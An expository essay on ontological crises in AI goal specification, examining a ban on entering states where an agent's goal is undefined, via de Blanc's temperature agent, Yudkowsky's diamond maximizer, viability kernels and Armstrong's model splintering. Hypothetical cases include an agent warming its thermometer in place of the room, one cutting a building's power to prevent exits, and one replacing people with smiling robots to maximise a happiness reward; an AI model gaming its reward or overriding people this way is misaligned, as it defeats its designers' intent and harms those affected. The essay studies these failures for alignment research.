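# Forbidding an agent to enter states where its goal is undefined

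## A goal that is defined only inside a theory

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions to reach a goal. A utility function usually represents the goal by giving each possible state of the world a number, higher for better states. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Whoever writes the function has to describe the states in some vocabulary, such as pieces and squares for a chess program or degrees for a thermostat. This vocabulary is called an ontology, and it consists of the kinds of things and properties the agent uses to describe the world.

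The ontology used to define a goal usually belongs to a theory, and theories hold only under certain conditions. Outside those conditions, the terms in the goal may refer to nothing, or to several things at once, and the utility function is then undefined. One blunt response is to forbid the agent from ever bringing the world into a state where its goal is undefined. An agent that obeyed this ban would never have to act on a meaningless goal, but it is much less clear whether anyone could state the ban precisely, or whether the agent could get anything done under it.

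### The temperature agent

De Blanc (2011) introduced the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* with the example of an agent that models the world using classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. This is easy to define in classical terms, because matter consists of atoms and temperature depends on how they move. If the agent's ontology is replaced with a quantum one, atoms are no longer fundamental, have no sharp outlines, and may not appear in the ontology at all. Without atoms, the agent's utility is undefined, because it depended on temperature, which depended on their motion. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has to work out what its old goal means in the new terms before it can plan how to pursue it.

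The designers might avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way and maximizes the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. For instance, an agent whose goal is for its thermometer to show 20 degrees can warm the thermometer instead of the room.

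De Blanc himself proposed translating states of the new ontology, O₁, into states of the old one, O₀, on which the utility function U is defined. If a map φ takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over such states, then applying φ first and U second gives a value to every state of O₁. De Blanc chose φ, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each ontology could simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state, predicting one step ahead and translating back should give the same result as predicting directly in the first ontology. The two ontologies should also agree about what the agent will observe.

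He tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old interior cells. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, which is the desired result.

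This result comes easily largely because the goal is the right-hand end, which the agent can see under either ontology. If the goal had been to stand in the third cell of four, the same map would give full value to the fourth cell of five and about half value to the middle one. That may be right, but nothing in either ontology would settle whether it is. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc, and noted that it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and is not computationally tractable for large ones.

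Near the end of the paper, de Blanc described another setup, in which the agent has a single model of the world and a partial utility function, one that assigns utilities to only some of the model's states. He wanted the agent to generalize this function to all the remaining states. The ban instead leaves the function partial and keeps the agent out of the states that have no assigned utility.

### Where a theory holds

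On this picture, the states with values are the ones that the theory behind the goal describes well. A theory's domain of validity, D for short, is the set of conditions under which its concepts and predictions hold. In the familiar case of Newtonian mechanics, *The Epistemology of Contemporary Physics* (2024) gives two famous restrictions on this domain. The theory applies only within a certain range of sizes, and it fails for things moving at speeds comparable to that of light.

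Newtonian mechanics becomes less accurate gradually as speed increases. For a car on a motorway, its formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², differs from the relativistic one by less than one part in a hundred trillion. At a tenth of the speed of light the error is about three quarters of one percent, and at nine tenths the true energy is more than three times Newton's figure. Because the error grows smoothly, D has an edge only once someone decides how much error is too much, and a rule that forbids crossing the edge depends on that decision.

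Physicists call a theory used on these terms an effective theory. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) illustrates the idea with balls rolling down inclined planes in a first-year laboratory, where nobody needs to model the atoms in the ball or the corrections from relativity. A student with an atomic clock and a scanning tunneling microscope would begin to see deviations from Newton's laws. In particle physics the limit is often a cutoff, an energy Λ above which physicists expect to need a new description. The ratio of the energy at hand to Λ indicates how far to trust the theory. The cutoff can also be a physical feature of the material, such as the spacing between atoms in a ferromagnet (*Novel Approaches to Renormalization Group Transformations*, 2020).

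Designers may not be able to solve this problem by waiting for a better theory and writing the goal in that. *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2020) suggests that all physical theories, properly formulated, are effective ones. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, described two camps of physicists. One expects a final theory underneath the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. The other expects an endless series of effective theories, each with its own laws and ontology. If the second camp is right, every goal written in physical terms is undefined beyond some boundary, however long designers wait.

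Suppose that de Blanc's agent runs the heating in a university physics building, and a group on the second floor traps a small cloud of atoms and cools it almost to absolute zero. Some kinds of atom keep moving however cold the cloud gets, because quantum mechanics does not let them all settle into the lowest state together. An agent that measures temperature by the motion of atoms would conclude that the cloud had stopped cooling. But the cloud is still getting colder if temperature is judged by which way heat would flow when the cloud touched something else. In an ordinary room the two tests agree, so the agent never has to choose between them. In the trap they disagree, so the classical goal has no single interpretation. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this sort of thing splintering. The world has moved from a state inside D to a state outside it, and we will call this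 move an exit.

### When the theory was wrong all along

A goal can also lose its meaning without any change in the world. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an agent programmed to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The agent starts with sensible-looking measures, such as increasing people's compassion and church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Its goal is now undefined, but the agent's actions didn't cause this, since there were no souls when it was switched on either.

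Tegmark thought that this could happen to any goal based on our present understanding of the world, and that only goals defined in terms of physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, were sure to stay well defined as the agent grew more intelligent. That exception seems too broad, because De Blanc's agent had a goal about a physical quantity and still ran into this problem.

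The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* credits the philosopher Steven Savitt with distinguishing, in 1974, theory change that keeps the old theory's entities from theory change that drops them. When physicists adopted electromagnetic theory, they revised many of their beliefs about light but kept it as an entity, identifying it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. Demons, by contrast, were dropped, because nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to be called a demon.

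Heat is like light in this respect. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. The entry argues that they should go on valuing warmth, since warm water is still as warm as before. By default, the value passes to whatever the valued thing turns out to consist of. In Tegmark's story, there is nothing for the value to pass to. Reinterpreting "soul" as "mind" would not be enough, because the programmers asked for souls in heaven, and "heaven" would need reinterpreting too.

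So learning that a theory is false does not by itself empty its domain. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false everywhere but still good enough across an enormous range of conditions, as is the classical notion of temperature in an ordinary room. The temperature agent can learn about quantum mechanics and still have a D to stay inside. For the soul agent, D is empty. An exit has to start from a state inside D, so this agent complies with a ban on exits whatever it does. Rewording the ban as "never be in a state outside D" is worse, because every available action then breaks it.

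What the soul agent would do instead depends on its design. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) considered agents that match their goal specifications to structures in a learned model. He wrote that if nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps searching its environment for something that does. An agent that searches indefinitely for souls might do harm, and the ban offers no protection against it.

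The rule restricts what the agent does to the world and leaves its beliefs free to change. A wider ban that also forbade the agent to learn anything that might leave its goal undefined might seem to cover this case too, but it would be a ban on inquiry. Tegmark's point was that the drive to model the world better conflicts with the drive to keep one's goals.

### The rule and what to ask of it

The rule forbids the agent from taking any action that moves the world from a state inside D to a state outside it, whatever the agent expects to gain. This is a hard prohibition, whereas a fixed penalty for each exit would still let the agent leave D if the expected gain were large enough. De Blanc and Tegmark described the problem that the rule is meant to prevent, but neither proposed such a rule.

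The main alternatives are to translate the goal into the new ontology, to give every state outside D some default value, or to have the agent ask people what they want. According to *ontology identification*, an essay about an agent told to make as much diamond as possible, nobody has a general method for translation. The same essay points out that an agent with a constant default value has no preference among states outside D, and plans for whatever small probability remains that the world is inside D. Asking people works only if the agent can still find them, and its concept of a person may have been part of the ontology that failed. The ban seems easier than these alternatives because it doesn't appear to require deciding what the goal would mean outside D.

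Whether forbidding these states really has little downside depends on four questions, which apply to every case that follows. The physics building example alone shows why none of them is trivial.

The sentence above leaves unclear exactly what the rule forbids. If the rule covers only exits from D, it has nothing to prohibit when the cloud of atoms is already cold as the agent starts work, because the world is outside D from the beginning. It is also unclear whether the rule forbids an action that has one chance in a million of leading to an exit.

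To detect the boundary of D, the agent needs a regime detector, which is a way to judge whether a state is outside D or a plan leads there. In the agent's classical terms, the cloud is a gas of slow atoms, and no law of classical physics gives the temperature at which classical physics fails. The designers could program in a threshold, but only for a boundary they already know about.

A hard prohibition with a strict D quickly paralyzes the agent, meaning that its rules permit no action or only useless ones. For example, the lamps in the building are probably LEDs, which work by quantum effects that classical physics does not cover, so a strict D forbids the agent to switch on the lights. A looser D allows this, but someone must then decide which quantum effects matter to a goal about temperature.

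The physicists, not the agent, cause the exit when they cool the atoms. If the rule governs only the agent's own actions, the agent can keep heating the corridors while they work. If its designers instead gave it the aim that no exit should ever happen, the simplest plan is to cut the power to the second floor. Stopping changes that other people or processes would have made is interference, and whether a ban leads to it depends on a difference in wording that is easy to miss.

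## A diamond maximizer forbidden to leave the world of atoms

The effect of the ban is easier to see with a goal simple enough to calculate with. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015) imagined an agent with vast computing power whose only task is to make as much diamond as it can. He chose diamond because it has a crisp physical definition, which avoids the difficulty of describing human values to a machine. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds (in which atoms share electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The agent's utility is the total time that all such atoms spend bonded in this way over the history of the universe, so a diamond adds more utility the longer it lasts. Yudkowsky thought that specifying such an agent was still extremely hard, and concluded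 that the complexity of human values is not the only reason goals are hard to specify.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a version of this agent called AIXI-atomic, which can only consider universes made of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. In its simulations each carbon atom is a basic object with a list of the atoms bonded to it, so a short program can count the ones bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation open to it is that a giant computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's webcam shows. So it tries to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer. Like the agent that wanted to send souls to heaven, AIXI-atomic had the wrong theory from the start, so forbidding it to enter states where its goal is undefined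 would not help.

The ban also doesn't help when a discovery splits a concept without any change in the world. A chemist who learns about neutrons finds that a few carbon atoms have eight instead of the usual six, and has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether chimpanzees count as people. The carbon-14 was there all along and is still made of atoms, so the agent has not entered a forbidden state.

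Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in comments on the entry that the diamond example is misleading. Diamond seems so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand in a fixed ontology, which he considered an obvious dead end for any real goal. An agent that had learned a concept could presumably use the same method to learn it again under a new physical theory. If he is right, the ban matters mainly for agents whose designers wrote the goal in one fixed ontology, such as the diamond maximizer below.

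### The missing term

Let D be the set of states in which all matter in the agent's workshop consists of atoms. D is limited to a region like the workshop because the universe as a whole is not in such a state, since the heat inside stars strips electrons from their nuclei. An exit happens when matter in the workshop stops being made of atoms.

By Yudkowsky's definition, a workshop containing only a hot gas of carbon nuclei and loose electrons has a utility of zero, because the nuclei still count as carbon and have no bonds. But an agent whose vocabulary starts with whole atoms cannot describe the gas at all. Other states outside D are hard to score even with nuclei in the vocabulary. The core of an old white dwarf star can be a crystal of carbon and oxygen nuclei that all share the same electrons, so no electron belongs to a bond between two particular atoms. Newspapers have called such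 stars giant diamonds. Giving these states a utility of zero would be a decision about what diamond means, and the ban was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

Suppose the agent can choose one of three plans for the day. It can wait while a small crystal grows, press graphite until it turns into diamond, or collide two blocks of graphite so that the shock turns them into diamond. People do make diamond with presses and shocks, but the numbers here are invented. Waiting yields 1 unit of diamond and has a 10⁻¹² chance of taking the world out of D. Pressing yields 10 units and has a 10⁻³ chance. Colliding yields 100 units and has a 0.1 chance, because the shock may be violent enough to tear the atoms apart. Each yield counts only if the world stays in D.

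The partial utility function U scores each state inside D by its amount of diamond. If a plan yields u units when the world stays in D, and its chance of exit is p, then its expected utility is

(1 − p) × u + p × U(exit)

and there is no such number as U(exit). Making p smaller does not help, because a sum with a missing term has no value however small the factor in front of that term. Waiting has only one chance in a trillion of going wrong, and its expected utility is exactly as undefined as that of colliding.

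An expected utility can also be undefined when every outcome has a utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it first lands heads, on toss n. The player wins 2ⁿ/n units if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. There are infinitely many outcomes, and their probability-weighted utilities add up to about 0.69 in one order and half that in another. The diamond agent's plans have only two outcomes each, so the order cannot matter, and their expected utilities are undefined because one of the two outcomes has no utility.

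A programmer might leave the exit term out of the sum. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a case of this in AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizing agent. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than one, and they interpreted the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They proved that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though nobody wrote this zero into its design. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are between 0 and 1, because zero is the lowest reward it can get, but will seek death if its rewards are all negative, because zero is then higher than any reward it could get by staying alive.

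The same thing would happen in the workshop. With the exit term left out, the three plans score about 1, 9.99 and 90, and a fourth plan, certain to destroy every atom in the room, scores 0 and comes last. If the designers instead score each state by how far it falls short of a quota of 1,000 units, waiting scores about −999, pressing −989 and colliding −810. The plan that destroys every atom still scores 0, so it now comes first. Subtracting 1,000 from all of an agent's utilities should not change its choices, but here it turns an agent that avoids exits into one that causes them. The designers therefore have to state explicitly how exits count.

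### Five versions of the rule

They could do this in at least five ways. The table gives each plan's score under each version, leaving aside how the agent could know the chances of an exit.

| Rule | Wait | Press | Collide | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of exit allowed | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | none |
| Exit has utility −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | no preference |
| Penalty K = 100 | 1 | 9.89 | 80 | collide |
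| Penalty K = 1,000 | 1 | 8.99 | −10 | press |
| Penalty K = 10,000 | 1 | −0.01 | −910 | wait |
| Chance of exit at most 10⁻² | 1 | 9.99 | ruled out | press |
| Expected utility given no exit | 1 | 10 | 100 | collide |

The most literal reading of the ban is zero tolerance, which allows only plans whose chance of exit is exactly zero. None of the three plans qualifies. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) discusses a principle many philosophers accept, that a rational agent gives probability zero only to contradictions. By this principle, even sitting still has some chance of exit, because the workshop's atoms could be torn apart meanwhile without contradiction, so zero tolerance rules out every plan.

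The designers might treat very small chances as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed this for gambling problems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and set the threshold at one in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores his chance of dying in the next twenty-four hours, which mortality tables put at about that level. Buffon's threshold would allow waiting and still rule out pressing. But people may be wrong to ignore a risk, and it is even less clear why an agent that makes diamonds should use a threshold based on human behavior.

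Another way to express an absolute ban is to give exits a utility of minus infinity. Any chance of an exit then makes a plan's expected utility minus infinity, so all three plans are equally bad and the agent has no reason to prefer waiting to colliding. Hájek found the same problem, with positive infinity, in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinitely good afterlife makes it rational to wager for God. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is still infinity. So does someone who goes for a beer, if there is any chance that they will end up wagering for God anyway, which means the argument recommends every act equally.

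Hájek considered two repairs that also apply to the ban. One is to break ties by probability, which George Schlesinger had proposed for the wager. The other is to use the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that become smaller when halved. With either repair, the agent in the workshop waits, because it minimizes the chance of exit and compares amounts of diamond only between plans with exactly the same chance. The hard prohibition can now rank plans, but the ranking is extreme. The agent would reject waiting in favor of a fourth plan that made no diamond and had an exit chance of 9 × 10⁻¹³, giving up its only unit of diamond to reduce a one-in-a-trillion risk by a tenth.

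No ordinary utility function can represent an agent with these preferences. Expected utility theory includes a continuity axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show that nothing can have infinite value. Suppose the diamond agent can have one unit for certain or take a gamble that yields a hundred units unless it leads to exit. The axiom requires some probability of exit at which the agent is indifferent between the two. Under a hard prohibition no such probability exists, because the agent takes the gamble when the chance of exit is zero and refuses it when the chance is any higher.

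A finite penalty K satisfies the axiom. Subtracting K for each exit gives an expected utility of about 1 for waiting, 9.99 − 0.001K for pressing and 90 − 0.1K for colliding. The agent collides if K is below about 808, presses if K is between 808 and about 8,990, and waits if K is higher. K is the number of units of diamond the designers would give up to avoid one exit. But it gives every state outside D the same utility, −K, whether the exit vaporized one crystal or the whole workshop. And a K large enough for one set of plans may be too small for the next. If colliding yielded 10,000 units instead of 100, the agent would collide at any penalty below about 89,990.

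A chance constraint instead limits the chance of exit and lets the agent choose any plan within that limit. At a limit of 10⁻⁴ the agent can only wait. At 10⁻² it can also press, and it does, while at 0.1 it collides. The limit does not determine how to rank the permitted plans, since their expected utilities are still undefined. The table ranks them by yield multiplied by the chance of staying in D, which again counts exits as zero. This is less of a problem when every permitted plan has a small chance of exit.

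The limit also gives the agent a reason to randomize. If it can choose its plan at random, it can collide with probability 1/11 and press otherwise. Its overall chance of exit is then exactly 10⁻², and its expected yield rises from 9.99 to about 17.3. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions* that the best policy under a nonzero risk limit is generally random, and that designers cannot rely on a penalty to reproduce it. In the workshop, the penalty that corresponds to the limit is about 808, where pressing and colliding score equally. But every mixture of the two also scores the same, including colliding every time, which has ten times the permitted risk.

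The remaining version computes expected utility on the condition that no exit happens. Every state it considers has a value, so no term is missing. The scores are 1, 10 and 100, and the agent collides. It would still collide if the chance of exit were 0.99, because it plans as if exits could not happen.

Conditioning on no exit differs from counting exits as zero. Arbital points out that for AIXI-atomic it makes no difference whether universes made of quarks have probability zero or all have the same utility. AIXI-atomic can't change which kind of universe it is in, so a constant utility for those universes adds the same amount to every plan's score. In the workshop, the plan itself affects the chance of exit. Suppose a plan yields 1,000 units if no exit happens, but has an exit chance of 0.95. If exits count as zero, it scores 50 and loses to colliding, which scores 90. Conditional on no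 exit, it scores 1,000 and wins.

Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, studied objectives of this form. In one of their examples, adapted to the workshop, a machine adds one unit of diamond half the time and destroys the atoms the other half, and the agent may stop whenever it likes. An agent that plans to use the machine n times will have n units if it is still in D afterwards. Planning one more use always scores higher, so there is no best plan. After twenty uses, the chance of still being in D is less than one in a million.

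In a variant of this example, a coin toss comes first. On heads the agent receives 100 units and stops, and on tails it gets the machine. If it never uses the machine, its conditional expectation is 50. If it would use the machine for ever, tails is certain to end in an exit and is excluded from the average, so its expectation is 100. By the formula that Baier and colleagues derived, the optimum is 102 uses, which scores very slightly above 100. The agent raises its average by almost certainly destroying the future in which it has less diamond. The best number of uses also depends on what the agent would have received on heads, even though the coin has already landed tails.

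### States with no way back

All five versions apply to a single choice, but an exit can become unavoidable some time before it happens. Suppose the agent launches two blocks of graphite towards each other, fast enough that the collision is certain to tear atoms apart. While the blocks are in the air, all the matter in the workshop still consists of atoms, so the state is inside D, but the agent can no longer stop the collision. A rule that checks only whether the next state is inside D would have allowed the launch.

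Control theorists handle this with the viability kernel, which Massiani and colleagues define as the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for all time. If leaving D counts as failure, the kernel is the part of D from which the agent can keep the world in D forever. To obey the ban over time, the agent has to stay inside the kernel, which is usually smaller than D.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a spaceship that hovers above the ground. Gravity grows stronger closer to the ground, and at each step the ship can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself fall. It has five states, numbered 1 to 5, and state 5 is a crash. States 1, 2 and 3 are in the kernel. In state 4 the ship is still undamaged, but a crash is unavoidable. In state 3, only one action prevents a crash, and the ship can never get back to states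 1 and 2.

When there are few enough states, a program can find the kernel by trimming, as in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018). It starts with every state-action pair that does not lead to immediate failure. It then deletes the pairs that lead to a state outside the current set, deletes states with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes.

Suppose the workshop's launcher can be idle, charged or fired. A fired launcher can only lead to an exit, so the program deletes the fired state and then the action of firing. If the agent can also discharge the launcher safely, the charged state stays in the kernel. If a charged launcher always fires sooner or later, the program deletes the charged state too, and on the next pass it deletes the action of charging. The ban then covers charging the launcher as well as tearing atoms apart, even though charging by itself harms no atoms.

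Inside the kernel, a finite penalty can replace a hard prohibition. Massiani and colleagues proved that if every action has one certain result and there is an upper limit on how long a doomed state can last before it fails, then the best policy never leaves the kernel once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold. Raising the penalty further does not change what is best inside the kernel. The penalty may have to be enormous if the agent gives little weight to the future. Over some period, the agent's concern for the future falls by a factor of e, and the threshold they derived grows by the same factor for each such period between the point of no return and the failure. A delay of ten periods multiplies it by roughly 22,000.

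The proof assumes that the agent has a completely safe policy to fall back on. No plan in the workshop is completely safe, and the kernel has to be redefined once chance is involved. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) requires that the agent can avoid failure with probability one. By that standard the workshop's kernel is empty, since even waiting has a small chance of exit, and the agent is back to zero tolerance. In the paper's simulations of a walk beside a cliff, agents were also rewarded for varying their actions. The more weight this reward had, the further the agents stayed from the edge, which protected them better against random slips but made the journey longer. A diamond maximizer that kept a similar margin from the edge of D would make less diamond.

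*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker definition, the counterpart of a chance constraint. A state is in the kernel if some policy can avoid failure with probability at least 1 − δ over the next T steps. With δ set to 10⁻² and T to one day, the workshop is inside the kernel because the agent can wait or press. It would be outside if the press and the growing crystal both broke down and the agent had no choice but to collide. A safety filter replaces any action that leaves the kernel with the closest one that does not. Increasing T shrinks the kernel, since risk accumulates over many actions, but if T is too short, the kernel can include states from which later failure is unavoidable. For example, an agent that looks one day ahead could start a reaction that will destroy the workshop's atoms on the second day, and the filter would allow it.

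All of these calculations work backwards from the edge of D, so they require knowing where the edge is and which actions lead across it. Heim and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need an accurate model. Their learning program tries actions, records which ones end in failure, and gradually estimates how many safe actions each state offers. They recommended it for systems that are hard to model and where failures are costly but not critical. The diamond maximizer cannot use this method, because each failure it learned from would be an exit from D.

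## Armstrong's default rule against situations where concepts come apart

The published proposal most similar to the ban concerns moral concepts instead of physical ones. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), Armstrong was working on how to combine one person's many partial preferences into a single utility function. Some of those preferences stop making sense in worlds very unlike our own, and he proposed giving such worlds a penalty by default.

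### Willing slaves

Armstrong's main example is a species of intelligent beings created to want to be slaves. The word "slave" normally connotes someone who suffers, wants to leave and stays only because of force. These connotations don't all hold for this species, so a preference against slavery no longer gives clear guidance. Some preferences remain clear, since people in that world would still know that they didn't want to be slaves themselves.

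If the species already exists, the immediate decision is easy, because there is no point in freeing beings who want to serve. It is harder to say whether anyone should change the species so that it wants freedom, or whether gradual manipulation would be any better than force. Armstrong suggested avoiding these questions by not creating the species, since robots without consciousness could do the work instead. He added in the comments that someone can oppose changing such beings once they exist and still prefer that nobody create them. Like the ban, his rule is about entering a situation and gives little help to anyone already in it.

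The rule automatically penalizes situations in which the connotations of a strong preference no longer go together. Armstrong wrote, "Initially at least, those should be treated as bad situations worth avoiding." The penalty is a default, which other preferences can override. For instance, the connotations of gender are already separating, and someone may have a meta-preference (a preference about how their own preferences should change) for trusting their own reflection on the matter. If they reflect and approve of the change, this can outweigh the penalty. Where no other preference applies, the penalty stands. Armstrong admitted that the rule overrides the person's own preferences to some extent, because they may not share the designers' added bias towards the status quo.

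Armstrong still gave distant situations a value, though he expected people's preferences about them to be weak, because some of the connotations behind those preferences are absent or reversed. Suppose that someone's remaining preferences about a world with willing slaves add up to +2. A penalty of 5 is then enough to rule out creating the species. But if creating it were the only way to cure a disease, and the cure was worth 40, the penalty would not stop them, whereas a hard prohibition would. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in such a world carries a penalty of only 0.005. Every outcome has a number, so the calculation has no missing term, as it did for the diamond maximizer.

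### Whether the penalty follows from maximization

One reader replied that the rule was "more of a theorem than an axiom". An agent that brings about whichever situation it estimates to be best will tend to pick one it has overestimated. If it underestimates a good situation, it only misses an opportunity. The agent should therefore guess low when in doubt.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 familiar situations with 1,000 distant ones, and the true values in both groups vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in its estimates of familiar situations have the same standard deviation. Its errors are ten times as large for distant situations, where the features its concepts group together no longer occur together. If the true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the familiar situation with the highest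 estimate will have an estimated value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3 on average. The distant situation with the highest estimate will have an estimated value of about 33 and a true value of about 0.3. An agent that trusts its estimates will therefore choose the distant situation and lose most of the value it could have had.

The reader proposed keeping a probability distribution over each situation's possible values. An agent that does this discounts each estimate according to how unreliable it is, so it chooses the familiar situation without an added penalty. Armstrong said he would consider this, and four years later he apparently agreed.

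But the argument supports a weaker rule than the original. Discounting moves the estimates for distant situations towards the average, and no lower. If every familiar situation were worth −3, this agent would choose a distant one, whereas a penalty of 5 would have kept it in familiar ones. The argument also assumes that each situation has a true value that the agent can misjudge. A partial utility function assigns no value outside D, so there is nothing there to overestimate. Armstrong seems to think that some moral concepts are like this. In 2020 he considered whether someone without a sense of identity could be happy, and concluded that the question has no answer until people choose one.

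### The rule in a formal model

That year he also formalized the idea, and *Model splintering formalism* sets out the definitions. A model M = {F, E, Q} consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q. Features are the properties and quantities the model uses, such as the temperature in room 3 at 12:01. A feature may have no value in some cases; for example, white light has no height. E contains the environments where the model is valid, so it corresponds to D. Q expresses the model's predictions as probabilities of some feature values given others.

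In a model M of an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, Q expresses the ideal gas law, and E is limited to standard conditions. A finer model M* adds the volume that the molecules themselves occupy, which differs from gas to gas, and uses the more complicated van der Waals equation. M* is a refinement of M if a map q takes some of the environments of M* onto all the environments of M, and if the predictions of M*, translated through q, are at least as good as those of M. Here q drops the size of the molecules, so a liter of gas in M corresponds to a liter of nitrogen, a liter of oxygen and so on in M*.

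If the agent has a reward function R on M, it needs a version R* for the finer model. Armstrong called R* a refactoring of R if

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every environment e* that q maps to an environment of M. In all other environments of M*, the equation leaves R* free. Armstrong therefore asked for natural refactorings, which also have to be simple in some sense. R splinters if there is no unique natural refactoring.

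Suppose the agent's reward is the amount of gas it stores. It could count the molecules or calculate the amount from the pressure, volume and temperature using the ideal gas law. For a mole of carbon dioxide in a 24-liter container at room temperature, the two methods differ by less than half a percent. If the agent compresses the gas into half a liter, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of about 50 bar, while the van der Waals equation predicts about 40. The calculation from pressure now gives only 0.8 of a mole, although no gas has escaped. The reward has splintered because the agent has two simple ways to extend it, and they give different results.

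Armstrong takes his example from Yudkowsky, who imagined a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that do. The first model uses only color and texture, and R counts red objects. A refinement adds shape and glow, so R could now count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or objects that don't glow, or take any weighted average of the four. This ambiguity is harmless as long as every object is a rube or a blegg, because all these counts are equal. Learning to tell red from reddish purple is also harmless if the new shades still match the other features. R splinters when a furry red cube turns up, because there is then one more red object than smooth objects.

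Under a strict definition, R would splinter even without the odd object, which hardly seems to matter among a billion rubes. A rule that counts every red object except one that arrives tomorrow also agrees with R on everything the agent has seen. If such a rule counted as a natural refactoring, any change in the world would splinter any reward. Armstrong therefore allowed for degrees of splintering, which depend on how simple a refactoring must be and how much disagreement is too much. Someone has to set both standards, just as someone must decide where Newtonian mechanics stops applying.

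Armstrong restated the 2019 rule in these terms. Let M₂ be a refinement that covers the world in general and splinters R, and let M₁ be the same model with a smaller set of environments, E₁. If E₁ leaves out the environments where natural refactorings disagree, R has a single meaning throughout E₁, so an agent that stays in E₁ never has to choose between meanings. In the factory example, E₁ would exclude furry red cubes but could include rubes in a new shade of red.

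E₁ can be larger than the domain of the old theory. Under a strict D, the agent in the physics building could not switch on the LED lamps. But the natural readings of its goal agree about the temperature of a lit room, so the lamps are inside E₁. Designers can use the same test to decide which quantum effects matter to a goal about temperature, since only those that make its natural readings disagree do. The test requires the finer model, M₂. An agent that knows only the old model cannot apply it, which limits the use of splintering as a regime detector.

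The agent also has to compare new situations with those from training. Suppose that every red object in training was a cube, and that the agent could see only color. It moves to a world that contains red eggs and goes on counting red objects. Later it learns to see shape, and still counts red objects. Neither step splinters its reward, but a direct step from training to the final model would have, because the training examples fit a count of cubes as well as a count of red objects. Armstrong concluded that an agent should check for splintering directly from its training model. An agent that checked each step only against the previous one could leave E₁ without detecting it.

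### Rewards for keeping the world familiar

Armstrong also tried to build a preference for familiar conditions into the reward itself. He worried that a reward learned from examples ignores anything that never varies among them. An agent trained to tell happy people from sad ones might replace people with humanoid robots, because all of its examples, happy and sad, were human.

He defined a feature-preserving reward R_M(e) = log Q(e), which is zero for an environment that is certain and becomes more negative as the environment becomes less probable under the original model. He suggested two ways to combine it with the training reward R. One is the product

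(max R − R) × R_M

where max R is the highest reward in the training environments. The other is the sum

R + α R_M

where α is a positive constant.

The two formulas can lead to opposite choices. Suppose R is a happiness score with a maximum of 10 in training. A world of ordinary people scores 7 and has probability 0.1, while a world of smiling robots scores 10 and has probability 10⁻¹². The table uses natural logarithms.

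| World | R | R_M | Product | Sum, α = 0.1 | Sum, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 7 | −2.3 | −6.9 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Smiling robots | 10 | −27.6 | 0 | 7.2 | −17.6 |

With the product, the agent chooses the robots. The formula multiplies a world's improbability by how far its reward falls short of the maximum, and the robots earn the maximum. The penalty therefore disappears in the worlds with the highest R, which a capable agent is trying to reach. If the robots could smile more widely than anyone in training and score 12, both factors would be negative and the product would be about +55. A robot world with probability 10⁻²⁴ would then score about +111, so the agent would prefer less familiar worlds.

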